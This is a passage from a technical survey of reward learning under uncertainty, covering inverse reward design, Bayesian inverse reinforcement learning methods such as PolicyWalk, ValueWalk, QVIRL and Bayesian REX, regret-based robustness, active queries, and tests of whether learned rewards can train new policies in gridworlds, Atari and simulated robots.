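With the original second candidate, the worst cases are 5 for the path and −10 for the ground, so the robot takes the path. After 20 is added to every reward under that candidate, the worst cases are 5 for the path and 8 for the ground, so the robot crosses the ground. The ground is still 15 worse than the path under the second candidate, and the mean still favours the ground by 1.2.

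Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned with a posterior over reward functions. If an engineer sets one option's reward to 0 under every candidate reward function, a worst-case agent will choose that option unless another beats it under all of them. Suppose a robot can stay on a path or cross the ground beside it. If the path is set to 0, the ground scores +3 or −15, and the robot stays on the path to avoid the −15. If the ground is set to 0 instead, the path scores −3 or +15, and the robot crosses the ground to avoid the −3.

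They considered three reference points:

- **The starting state.** A robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** The robot tends towards the features it would have met there.
- **The other available paths.** The robot prefers paths that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

Training behaviour worked best in the gridworld, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation. A robot that starts in the middle of a road, for example, shouldn't treat staying put as the safe option.

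The same difficulty affects ensembles, whose members can have different zero points. Subtracting each member's score for a common reference answer from its other scores removes this difference, but pessimism then favours answers close to that reference.

Noiseless comparisons also leave the scale of each candidate reward function undetermined, and fixing the zero doesn't settle it. A candidate multiplied by 100 would dominate the average, so even an agent that only maximises the mean needs a common scale for the candidates.

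### Choosing among feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid an arbitrary zero by using regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward. They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence, and don't assign probabilities to the rewards in it. They find each policy's largest regret over this set, then choose the policy for which that regret is smallest.

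In the example, taking the path has a regret of 3 if the ground is good and 0 if it is bad. Crossing the ground has a regret of 0 if it is good and 15 if it is bad. If the robot has to pick one, it takes the path. It can do slightly better by choosing at random and crossing the ground one time in six, which limits its expected regret to 2.5 under either reward. Adding 20 to both options under one candidate reward doesn't change any of these numbers, because the best option also gains 20.

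This approach also measures how much an ambiguity matters, whereas Skalse and colleagues treated ambiguity as harmless only if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions, which are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the other. The best action depends on the reward, but an agent that always takes the first action loses at most Δ. They propose mixing the first two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward. For Δ = 0.1, the best mixture takes the first action ten times in eleven and loses at most about 0.09.

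They tested the idea on a related problem, estimating how much a simulated person prefers one driving policy to another. The true difference in return was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. That is half the largest possible error from picking an arbitrary reward that fitted the feedback, which was 1.64. The feedback was still too weak to show which policy the person preferred.

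Ignoring probabilities can make the method very cautious. The robot would still take the path five times in six if the chance of bad ground were one in a million. If the evidence leaves both a reward and its negative possible, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no policy can guarantee less than half the largest possible regret. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm can only compare two policies, and planning under their rule may be harder.

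### Good options that look unfamiliar

A cautious robot that stays on the path gives up 1.2 units of reward on average, and it would have done better on the ground nine times in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

Caution matters more because errors in a learned reward are usually related. If the robot met a hundred patches of ground, each with an unrelated one-in-ten chance of being bad, caution would make little sense, because crossing them all would have only about a 2 per cent chance of earning less than taking the path every time. But if a single uncertain weight determines the value of all hundred patches, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, when the path would have earned 500. It also doesn't learn from the first crossing, because it doesn't observe the true reward unless someone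 tells it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve the problem of excessive caution. In the example, a reliable answer lets a cautious robot cross good ground, which raises its average return from 5 to 7.7, minus the penalty for asking.

Pessimistic rules differ on whether the robot should ask a question. Suppose asking reduces its reward by 0.5. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the path, which guarantees 5, because asking would leave it with 4.5 if the ground turned out to be bad. It would make the same choice however small the reduction. Under Lazzati and Metelli's rule, the robot asks, because asking has a regret of 0.5 whichever reward is true, while the lowest regret it can guarantee without asking is 2.5. A penalty of one standard deviation also favours asking, which scores 6.3 against 5 for the path.

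Asking works only if the robot is uncertain about the rewards it has estimated wrongly. If all the members of an ensemble share an error, their agreement produces no penalty and gives the robot no reason to ask. *Value Uncertainty*, a page from a course on AI alignment, describes an ideal planner that avoids anything catastrophic under any plausible reward while gathering information efficiently. It notes that guarantees may fail in practice if the model of rewards and people is wrong or if the planner only approximates the posterior.

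## Gridworld and Atari experiments with Bayesian inference over rewards

Planning pessimistically and choosing good questions both require a posterior over reward functions, which takes a lot of computation. To judge how well a candidate reward explains a demonstration, a learner must first work out the best behaviour under that reward. Researchers have therefore tested posteriors mostly in gridworlds, small maps made of squares, and more recently in Atari games.

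### A random walk through reward functions

With no other information, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior that treats every reward between a lower and an upper limit as equally probable in each state. A normal distribution around 0 suits tasks in which most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a few valuable goals.

The likelihood uses the value of each action. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For each candidate reward, the demonstrator is assumed to choose actions by the Boltzmann model, with these values as the returns of the options. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the resulting probabilities over its steps. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, but nobody can list all the candidates. Even with only ten possible rewards per square, a map of 64 squares has 10⁶⁴ reward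 functions. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them with a random walk:

1. Pick a random reward function and find its best policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one small step away.
3. Compute the action values under the proposal, and update the policy if it is no longer the best.
4. Accept the proposal if its posterior probability is higher. If it is only a third as probable as the current reward function, accept it one time in three.
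5. Return to step 2.

After enough steps, the share of time the walk spends at each reward function approximates that function's posterior probability. Step 4 uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1 cancels out.

Step 3 is the slow part because it requires solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk starts from the previous best policy, which usually needs only small changes. This works in a gridworld, but in an Atari game, finding a good policy for one reward function can take hours.

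Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents that had either stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less true reward.

### Working backwards from values

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the random walk with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, here a normal one, to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In their method, AVRIL, one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. A second network outputs a single set of action values, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. AVRIL does not have to solve a planning problem at each step.

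AVRIL learned from intensive-care records and predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than competing methods. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the records can't show whether the inferred distribution over rewards was right.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to sampling but reversed the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values and derives the reward from them:

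R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q*(s′,a′)).

In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, for example, staying in B has a value of 10 and moving from A to B has a value of 9. The rewards are then 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for staying in B and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for moving there. Computing rewards from values takes one subtraction per action, whereas computing values from rewards requires planning. The calculation also shows which direction raises the posterior probability, so the sampler can take long steps without landing on improbable rewards.

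The table gives the seconds needed to produce one effective sample, a measure that accounts for similarity between successive samples. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same improved step rule as ValueWalk.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk, improved steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the nine-state world, the true reward was 10 at the goal and −30 on one dangerous square. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, centred near the true reward in almost every state. At the goal, the posterior also included mildly negative rewards, because the demonstrator might have gone there only to escape worse squares.

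AVRIL's distribution was much narrower and gave the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous square extremely low probability. Bajgar and colleagues explain that AVRIL ties the reward to a single estimate of the action values, so it omits uncertainty about them. AVRIL also had no model of the environment, which made the comparison unfair. A version that had one corrected the reward estimate for the dangerous square, which the demonstrator never visited.

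ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, it took between 2 and 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### Checking the intervals against the truth

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution to the action values and derives the rewards from it. It also represents how errors in different action values are correlated, which matters because the demonstrator's choices reveal only differences between those values.

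The experiment used 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Samples from ValueWalk served as the exact posterior. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The cautious policy maximises the average return in the worst tenth of the method's own posterior.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
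| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| True return, policy for the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |
| True return, cautious policy | 76 | 67 | 37 |

Choosing a cautious policy improved the true return only for AVRIL, whose posterior was poor. It made no real difference with ValueWalk and lowered the return slightly with QVIRL. Under the exact posterior, the policy with the highest true return looked risky, with an average return of −4 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 62 for ValueWalk's cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the policy with the highest true return doesn't avoid the others.

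A small gridworld with a known true reward can reveal errors in an approximation, as it did for AVRIL, but it is a weak test of the assumptions behind the posterior. If the true rewards come from the learner's prior and the demonstrator follows the learner's model, an exact posterior is automatically calibrated, meaning that its 90 per cent intervals contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time on average. These gridworlds nearly met both conditions because they had normally distributed rewards and a simulated Boltzmann demonstrator. A human demonstrator might not follow the learner's model, and then even ValueWalk's intervals could be wrong.

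Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the raw pixels of two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps a single estimate. Representing uncertainty therefore reduced performance only slightly. The researchers also checked how well QVIRL predicted new actions by the demonstrator, but didn't test its reward intervals in the games.

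### Rankings in place of planning

Learning from comparisons avoids the planning problem. To calculate how well a reward function explains a preference between two recorded games, a learner only has to add up the rewards in each recording and apply the Bradley-Terry model. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation in a method called Bayesian REX.

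In the Atari experiments, a neural network first learns to turn each game screen into 64 numbers, or features, by training on the rankings and on side tasks such as predicting the next screen. Every layer except the last is then frozen. The last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 features, and only its weights are sampled. The feature totals for each recording never change, so the learner computes them once. A laptop took about five minutes to draw 100,000 samples. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours to draw a single sample on a powerful graphics processor.

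Each game came with 12 mediocre demonstrations, ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the scores from the agents. They trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the most probable reward. T-REX, an earlier method, learns a single reward from the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
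| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Policies trained on the posterior mean reward scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games and higher than T-REX in three. Policies trained on the most probable reward scored slightly higher than those trained on the mean in two games, but far lower in Enduro. Ramachandran and Amir had warned that the most probable reward represents a posterior poorly when it has several peaks.

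The experimental design limits these results in two ways. The rankings came from the true scores, so they contained no mistakes. The posterior covers only the last layer's weights, so it treats the 64 features as certain. If those features leave out something important on the screen, no sample of the weights can restore it.

### Bounding how badly a policy might do

An engineer can also use a posterior over rewards to check a finished policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the policy's regret under each. They sort the regrets and find the value that 95 per cent fall below, then move slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, they would take the 961st value instead of the 950th.

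In 200 random gridworlds, this bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true regret was below the bound 98 per cent of the time. An earlier bound that requires no prior gave 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

The bound also ranked three driving policies correctly after a single demonstration of safe driving. It was 0.85 for a policy that kept to the right and avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound that did not use the probabilities ranked the safe policy last, because that policy spent its time in different lanes from the demonstrator, and a reward function based only on lanes would penalise that heavily.

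Brown and colleagues applied the same idea to Atari, this time with a lower bound on return. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored 0 but kept the game running for 99,994 steps. Its mean return under the posterior was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of a policy whose true score was 2,587. The idle policy's predicted reward was about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the other policy, but it accumulated over a much longer game. The lower bound ranked the two policies correctly, at −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the other.

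The Breakout results were less clear. In the table, the lower bound is the fifth percentile of the policy's return under the posterior. The last two columns show the results after the researchers added one recording of the best policy and one of the idle policy to the rankings.

| Policy | True score | Mean | Lower bound | New mean | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
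| Partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, an engineer who relied on the lower bound would have rejected by far the best policy and preferred one that never released the ball. The demonstrations had scored 32 at most, so they contained no evidence about whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Two more rankings were enough to rank both policies correctly, but the researchers already knew which two recordings to add and how to rank them.

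### A written reward as evidence

Alice's robot has a written reward to learn from and no demonstrations, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that reward as evidence only about good behaviour in training. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote and w* the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, when the robot follows w̃ in training. The true return of that behaviour is w*·φ̃, and the observation model is

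P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β·w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

The normalising constant Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written. Suppose there were only two. "Avoid grass" sends the robot along a dirt route, and "ignore grass" sends it across the lawn. Alice wrote "avoid grass", and β is 1.

| Candidate true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability of writing "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
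| Grass is bad | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Grass and lava are bad | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Grass is bad, and every route earns 100 extra | 107 | 105 | 0.88 |
| Grass is harmless | 7 | 8 | 0.27 |

The first two candidates predict what Alice wrote equally well, because the training map has no lava. Without Z, the extra 100 would make the third candidate e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the first, even though the bonus doesn't affect which route is better.

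Z is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible written rewards, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of written rewards and plans for each. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over all possible routes, which leads to the method described earlier, where the robot's training behaviour is treated as β expert demonstrations.

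### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on gridworlds called Lavaland. Apart from the targets, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. One robot followed the written reward literally, while the other sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

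There were four versions of the task:

- **Unexpected lava.** The robot can recognise lava, but the training maps contain none, so the weight that the written reward gives it is arbitrary.
- **Broken correlation.** Two sensors agree about the terrain in training. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A written reward that relies on the deceived sensor sends the literal robot into the lava.
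- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava detector. Each square produces 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain, and a linear regression on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target turns them into a reward.
- **Classifier.** The robot first labels each square as grass, dirt or target, then looks up the reward for that label.

In the first three versions, the uncertain robot entered lava in a much smaller share of runs than the literal one, though the paper gives the shares only as bars in a chart. In the version with the broken correlation, for example, a reward based on the other sensor explains Alice's choice equally well, so the uncertain robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

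All the methods did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, and there is a good chance it will mistake at least one lava square for a target. The uncertain robot's inference problem is also harder, because it has to infer both a linear reward that explains behaviour planned on the labels and the remaining uncertainty about that reward. A realistic robot is more likely to have a classifier like this than a ready-made lava detector.

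The measure also favours caution, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score and the test maps contained no unfamiliar terrain that was good. Lavaland therefore shows that the posterior can identify terrain that the written reward gives no information about, but it doesn't show how much useful reward the robot loses by avoiding all of it.

### Asking the designer or the demonstrator

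Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the idea of asking the designer follow-up questions for future work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann and colleagues, 2018) does this by having the designer compare candidate reward functions. In Lavaland, such a comparison gives information about lava only if the candidates lead to different behaviour on the map the designer has in mind. If Alice still pictures a map with only grass and dirt, her answer can't reveal anything about lava.

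Other experiments also query a demonstrator, but they choose the state where the next demonstration starts, whereas Villin and colleagues choose its dynamics. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute the regret bound for each state and ask about the state where it is highest. The robot stops asking once every bound is below a chosen limit. In gridworlds with 48 features, this method, ActiveVaR, reduced the loss faster than random queries.

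Querying the demonstrator in states where its actions are hardest to predict can fail completely. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a gridworld with a "jail", a corner that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally bad, so the demonstrator acts at random. An earlier method that sought out unpredictable actions queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful, because it did not distinguish randomness in the demonstrator's actions (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty about the reward (epistemic uncertainty).

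PAC-EIG, the paper's own method, requests the demonstration expected to most reduce uncertainty about whether the learner's chosen action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. In the jail world, it found the best policy within 10 requests in all 16 runs. In a world of 100 squares with two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret by the 50th request. ActiveVaR did worse there, but it roughly matched the new methods when the agent could start anywhere.

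Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected number of questions the learner needs to be at least 1 − δ sure that its regret is below ε. They describe it as the first such guarantee for active learning from noisy demonstrators. The limit is extremely loose. For 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion questions. The proof shows that learning can't get stuck the way it did in the jail, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many questions to expect.

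The quality of the posterior limits how well any of these methods can work. When Bajgar and colleagues used the same rule for choosing questions with three different posteriors, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk in gridworlds, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions.

### When the posterior is wrong

A posterior can assign probability only to the rewards that the engineer allowed for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its colour values, because no weighted sum of those values is likely to match the true reward. On the Lavaland maps, for instance, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow is an equal mixture of red and green, so if the colours are pure, a weighted sum always gives

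reward(target) = reward(lava) + reward(grass).

If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Every reward that fits the familiar terrain then gives lava the highest value on the map, so a worst-case planner has no candidate reward that penalizes it. More training data of the same kind would only make the robot more confident.

The model of the demonstrator can be wrong too. Brown and Niekum simulated demonstrators who acted at random 20 per cent of the time. When the learner assumed a β of 50, which treats demonstrators as almost perfect, its regret bounds were often too low. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were nearly always correct. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so an engineer who copied one of those values could easily have ended up with bounds that were too low. Brown and Niekum could detect the mistake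 because they knew the true reward, but a household robot has no known true reward to check its bounds against.

Conflict between sources can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose demonstrations suggest that a weight is 0 and a written reward suggests that it is 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under a flat prior, multiplying the two likelihoods gives a posterior centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot is more confident than either source alone would make it, but about a value that both sources make extremely improbable. The calculation is correct if both models of the person are right, but then the sources would almost never disagree this much.

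Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when two reward functions learned from different sources conflict, and at least one was learned using a wrong model, the robot should fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, mixes the behaviours that the two rewards would produce, in varying proportions, and infers which rewards could explain each mixture. The resulting distribution covers a range of compromises between the sources. In a toy environment, the method balanced caution well with keeping the information on which the sources agreed. The method doesn't identify which source is wrong, so someone still has to investigate the disagreement.

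## Simulated robot experiments that train new policies on a fixed learned reward

Simulated robots have continuous positions and speeds, so researchers can't list their states as they can in a gridworld, and sampling reward functions from a posterior is slow. Most experiments instead train one neural network as the reward model, or average a few. Researchers then freeze the reward model and run a relearning test, in which they train a new policy on it. In simulation, they can score the new policy with the true reward, which a programmer wrote and hid from the learner.

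In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call the policy that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and the new policy the relearner. The sampler's return is weak evidence about the final reward model because a series of reward models trained the sampler. Early versions might have taught a robot to move forward, so that the last version only had to maintain its running. The relearner starts by moving randomly and learns only from the last version.

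A failed relearner doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the sampler's policy for the environment where it trained. But McKinney and colleagues argue that in that case the method has learned a policy, not a reward. An engineer who wants to switch to a stronger training algorithm or a different robot needs a reward that can train a new policy from scratch. Before their study, researchers who learned rewards from comparisons had seldom tested whether their rewards could do this. An Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues included such a test but covered it in only half a page.

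### A better sampler and a worse reward

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. A program chose the preferred clip in each pair, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward. The researchers varied only the sampler's total training time, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each.

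Longer training raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners'. An engineer who chose the setting by the sampler's return alone would have picked the one that produced the worst reward models.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is too few examples of poor behaviour. When the sampler trained for 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas 1 million steps gave a more even spread from bad to good. Training a reward model mostly on comparisons between fast runs and slightly faster ones provides little evidence about how a stumbling robot should improve, and a new policy starts out stumbling. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't test whether adding clips of poor running to the 8-million-step data would restore relearning.

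The effect didn't appear in a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 10 in one corner. Relearners there did slightly better than their samplers. Longer training didn't hurt them, even though the learned rewards drifted away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, according to a distance measure that ignores potential shaping and scale. The researchers suggest that a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy in every round or never explores enough to learn anything, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

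### Spurious rewards in the other room

A second, 20-by-20 grid world shows more directly what can go wrong. A wall with a gap two squares wide divides it into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers soon learned to stay there, so few of the 2,500 comparisons showed the outside room. The researchers then computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward, which searches thoroughly for high scores.

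Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The networks had given some unvisited squares a higher reward than any square inside, and the relearners went there. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so the difference did not show in their scores.

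Averaging networks helps because an agent that picks the square with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated, and averaging shrinks the overestimates. Suppose the outside room has 200 squares and a network's errors there are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate is then about 2.7 on average. If five networks make unrelated errors, the standard deviation of their mean error is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the largest overestimate falls to about 1.2. If the inside room is better by 2, an agent using a single network will usually go outside, while one using the average usually won't.

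This benefit came only from the ensemble's mean, since the relearners weren't pessimistic and their training didn't use the disagreement between the networks. McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help on larger problems, where relearning may fail for other reasons.

### Separating the goal from the route

The relearning test is harder when the robot's body or surroundings change as well. The best-known experiments of this kind use adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator network learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's while the agent learns to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. If the agent matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator gives every step a probability of 0.5, which makes it useless as a reward for training a new policy.

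Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a discriminator from which an engineer can extract a reward. Their method, AIRL, estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The network h acts as a potential and can absorb the shaping, and after training the engineer keeps only g. If f can be any function of state and action, it becomes the expert's advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the expert expects from that state. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9 and a perfect expert, the advantage is 0 for moving to B and for staying there, −0.9 for staying in A and −1.9 for leaving B. This reward penalises every departure from the expert's behaviour, so it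 gives poor guidance when that behaviour no longer works.

Making g depend only on the state helped in a random world with 16 states, as the proofs about state-only rewards would suggest. After the researchers changed the dynamics, the state-only reward led to the best policy, while the policy trained on a reward that depended on both states and actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

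Another experiment used a maze in which the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. The agent reached the goal consistently only with a state-only reward learned by AIRL. The other learned rewards sent the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

In the third test, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forward, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. To move forward, it now had to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant didn't move forward, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl.

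Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On the unmodified HalfCheetah task, AIRL's agent had a return of 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert.

### How good is the disabled ant?

Other researchers have repeated the disabled-ant test with mixed results. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) proposed *f-IRL*, which compares how often the expert and the agent visit each state and raises the reward where the expert goes more often. They first ran an ordinary relearning test on four intact simulated robots, with one expert demonstration for each. New policies trained on the finished *f-IRL* rewards reached between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return. Their version of AIRL reached 19 per cent on HalfCheetah while the reward was still being learned, and a new policy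 trained on the finished reward scored slightly below zero. This version of AIRL failed to imitate the expert at all on the other three robots, even after a lot of tuning.

The researchers couldn't match Fu and colleagues' AIRL result on the disabled ant, so they quoted the published figure. They also quoted −29.9 as the copied policy's score on the ant, but that was its score in the maze. Its score on the ant was −58.8.

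In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) solved the changed maze with a version of AIRL, though results varied widely between runs. But again, no new policy trained on the learned reward learned to move the disabled ant properly. Arnob suspects that the particular leg lengths may have favoured the original method.

The table collects the returns on the disabled ant. TRPO and SAC are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, of which SAC is the newer.

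| What the ant learned from | Algorithm | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | none | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, state-only | TRPO | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | TRPO | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | SAC | 141.1 |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method | SAC | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, best run with up to 50 demonstrations | SAC | 232.5 |
| True reward, in the AIRL experiments | TRPO | 315.5 |
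| True reward, in Arnob's experiments | SAC | 1,089 |

AIRL's reward produced 41 per cent of the return that the true reward produced with the same algorithm, which was 315.5. Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL with the same figure, and its average result was 45 per cent of it. However, they trained their ants with SAC, which Arnob found reaches 1,089 on the true reward, and f-IRL's average is only 13 per cent of that. This percentage is rough because the two SAC experiments may differ in details, but the ant can clearly earn more than 315.5. The learned rewards taught it to move in the right direction, but it still missed most of the possible return.

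Some studies report better results. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), new policies for a crippled ant and a changed maze almost matched the expert's scores in all five trials. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used PPO while learning the reward and SAC to train new policies on it. To check that success didn't depend on when reward learning stopped, the researchers froze the reward at five random points late in training as well as at the end. Policies trained on each version performed well in a maze and an ant task.

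The algorithm used during reward learning may explain part of the disagreement. The two failed attempts to reproduce AIRL on the ant used SAC at that stage, while the original used TRPO and the 2024 version used PPO. Results also depend on how the ant's body is changed. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL's reward gave a return of 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long.

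### Discriminators that forget

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found that adversarial methods also train on few examples of poor behaviour. The discriminator is always trained against the current agent, so as the agent improves, the discriminator receives fewer of these examples and gradually loses its ability to recognise poor behaviour.

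To test this, they saved the discriminator every five rounds while an agent learned to imitate a HalfCheetah expert. They then applied each saved version to steps from every stage of another agent's training on the true reward. Early discriminators were good at identifying poor running. The final ones gave poor running a higher reward than good running, so a beginner trained on them would have had an incentive to keep running poorly.

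The proposed remedy, DARL, averages all the saved discriminators, about 100 of them, so that some members of the ensemble still recognise clumsy steps. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these come from different stages of one training run. DARL also passes states and actions through encoders that learn to discard information about the next state, which makes it harder for the discriminator to learn reward shaping that depends on the training environment's dynamics.

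The researchers tested the rewards under 20 randomly chosen gravity strengths, from about half to nearly twice the Earth's. They measured how often the learned and the true reward agreed on whether the latest round of training had improved the new policy. Random guessing would match the true reward's result about half the time.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | Ordinary discriminator | Discriminator that keeps old data |
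|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster. Training on the other learned rewards did not produce useful policies. AIRL did badly even though Luo and colleagues used PPO, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can't explain all of AIRL's failures.

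When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, the ant trained with DARL did much worse than one that kept its old policy. DARL's results also depend heavily on how strongly the encoders discard information. The best setting was more than 3,000 times as large for the ant as for two of the other robots, and an engineer would have trouble finding it without a true reward to test against.

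### One good score is not enough

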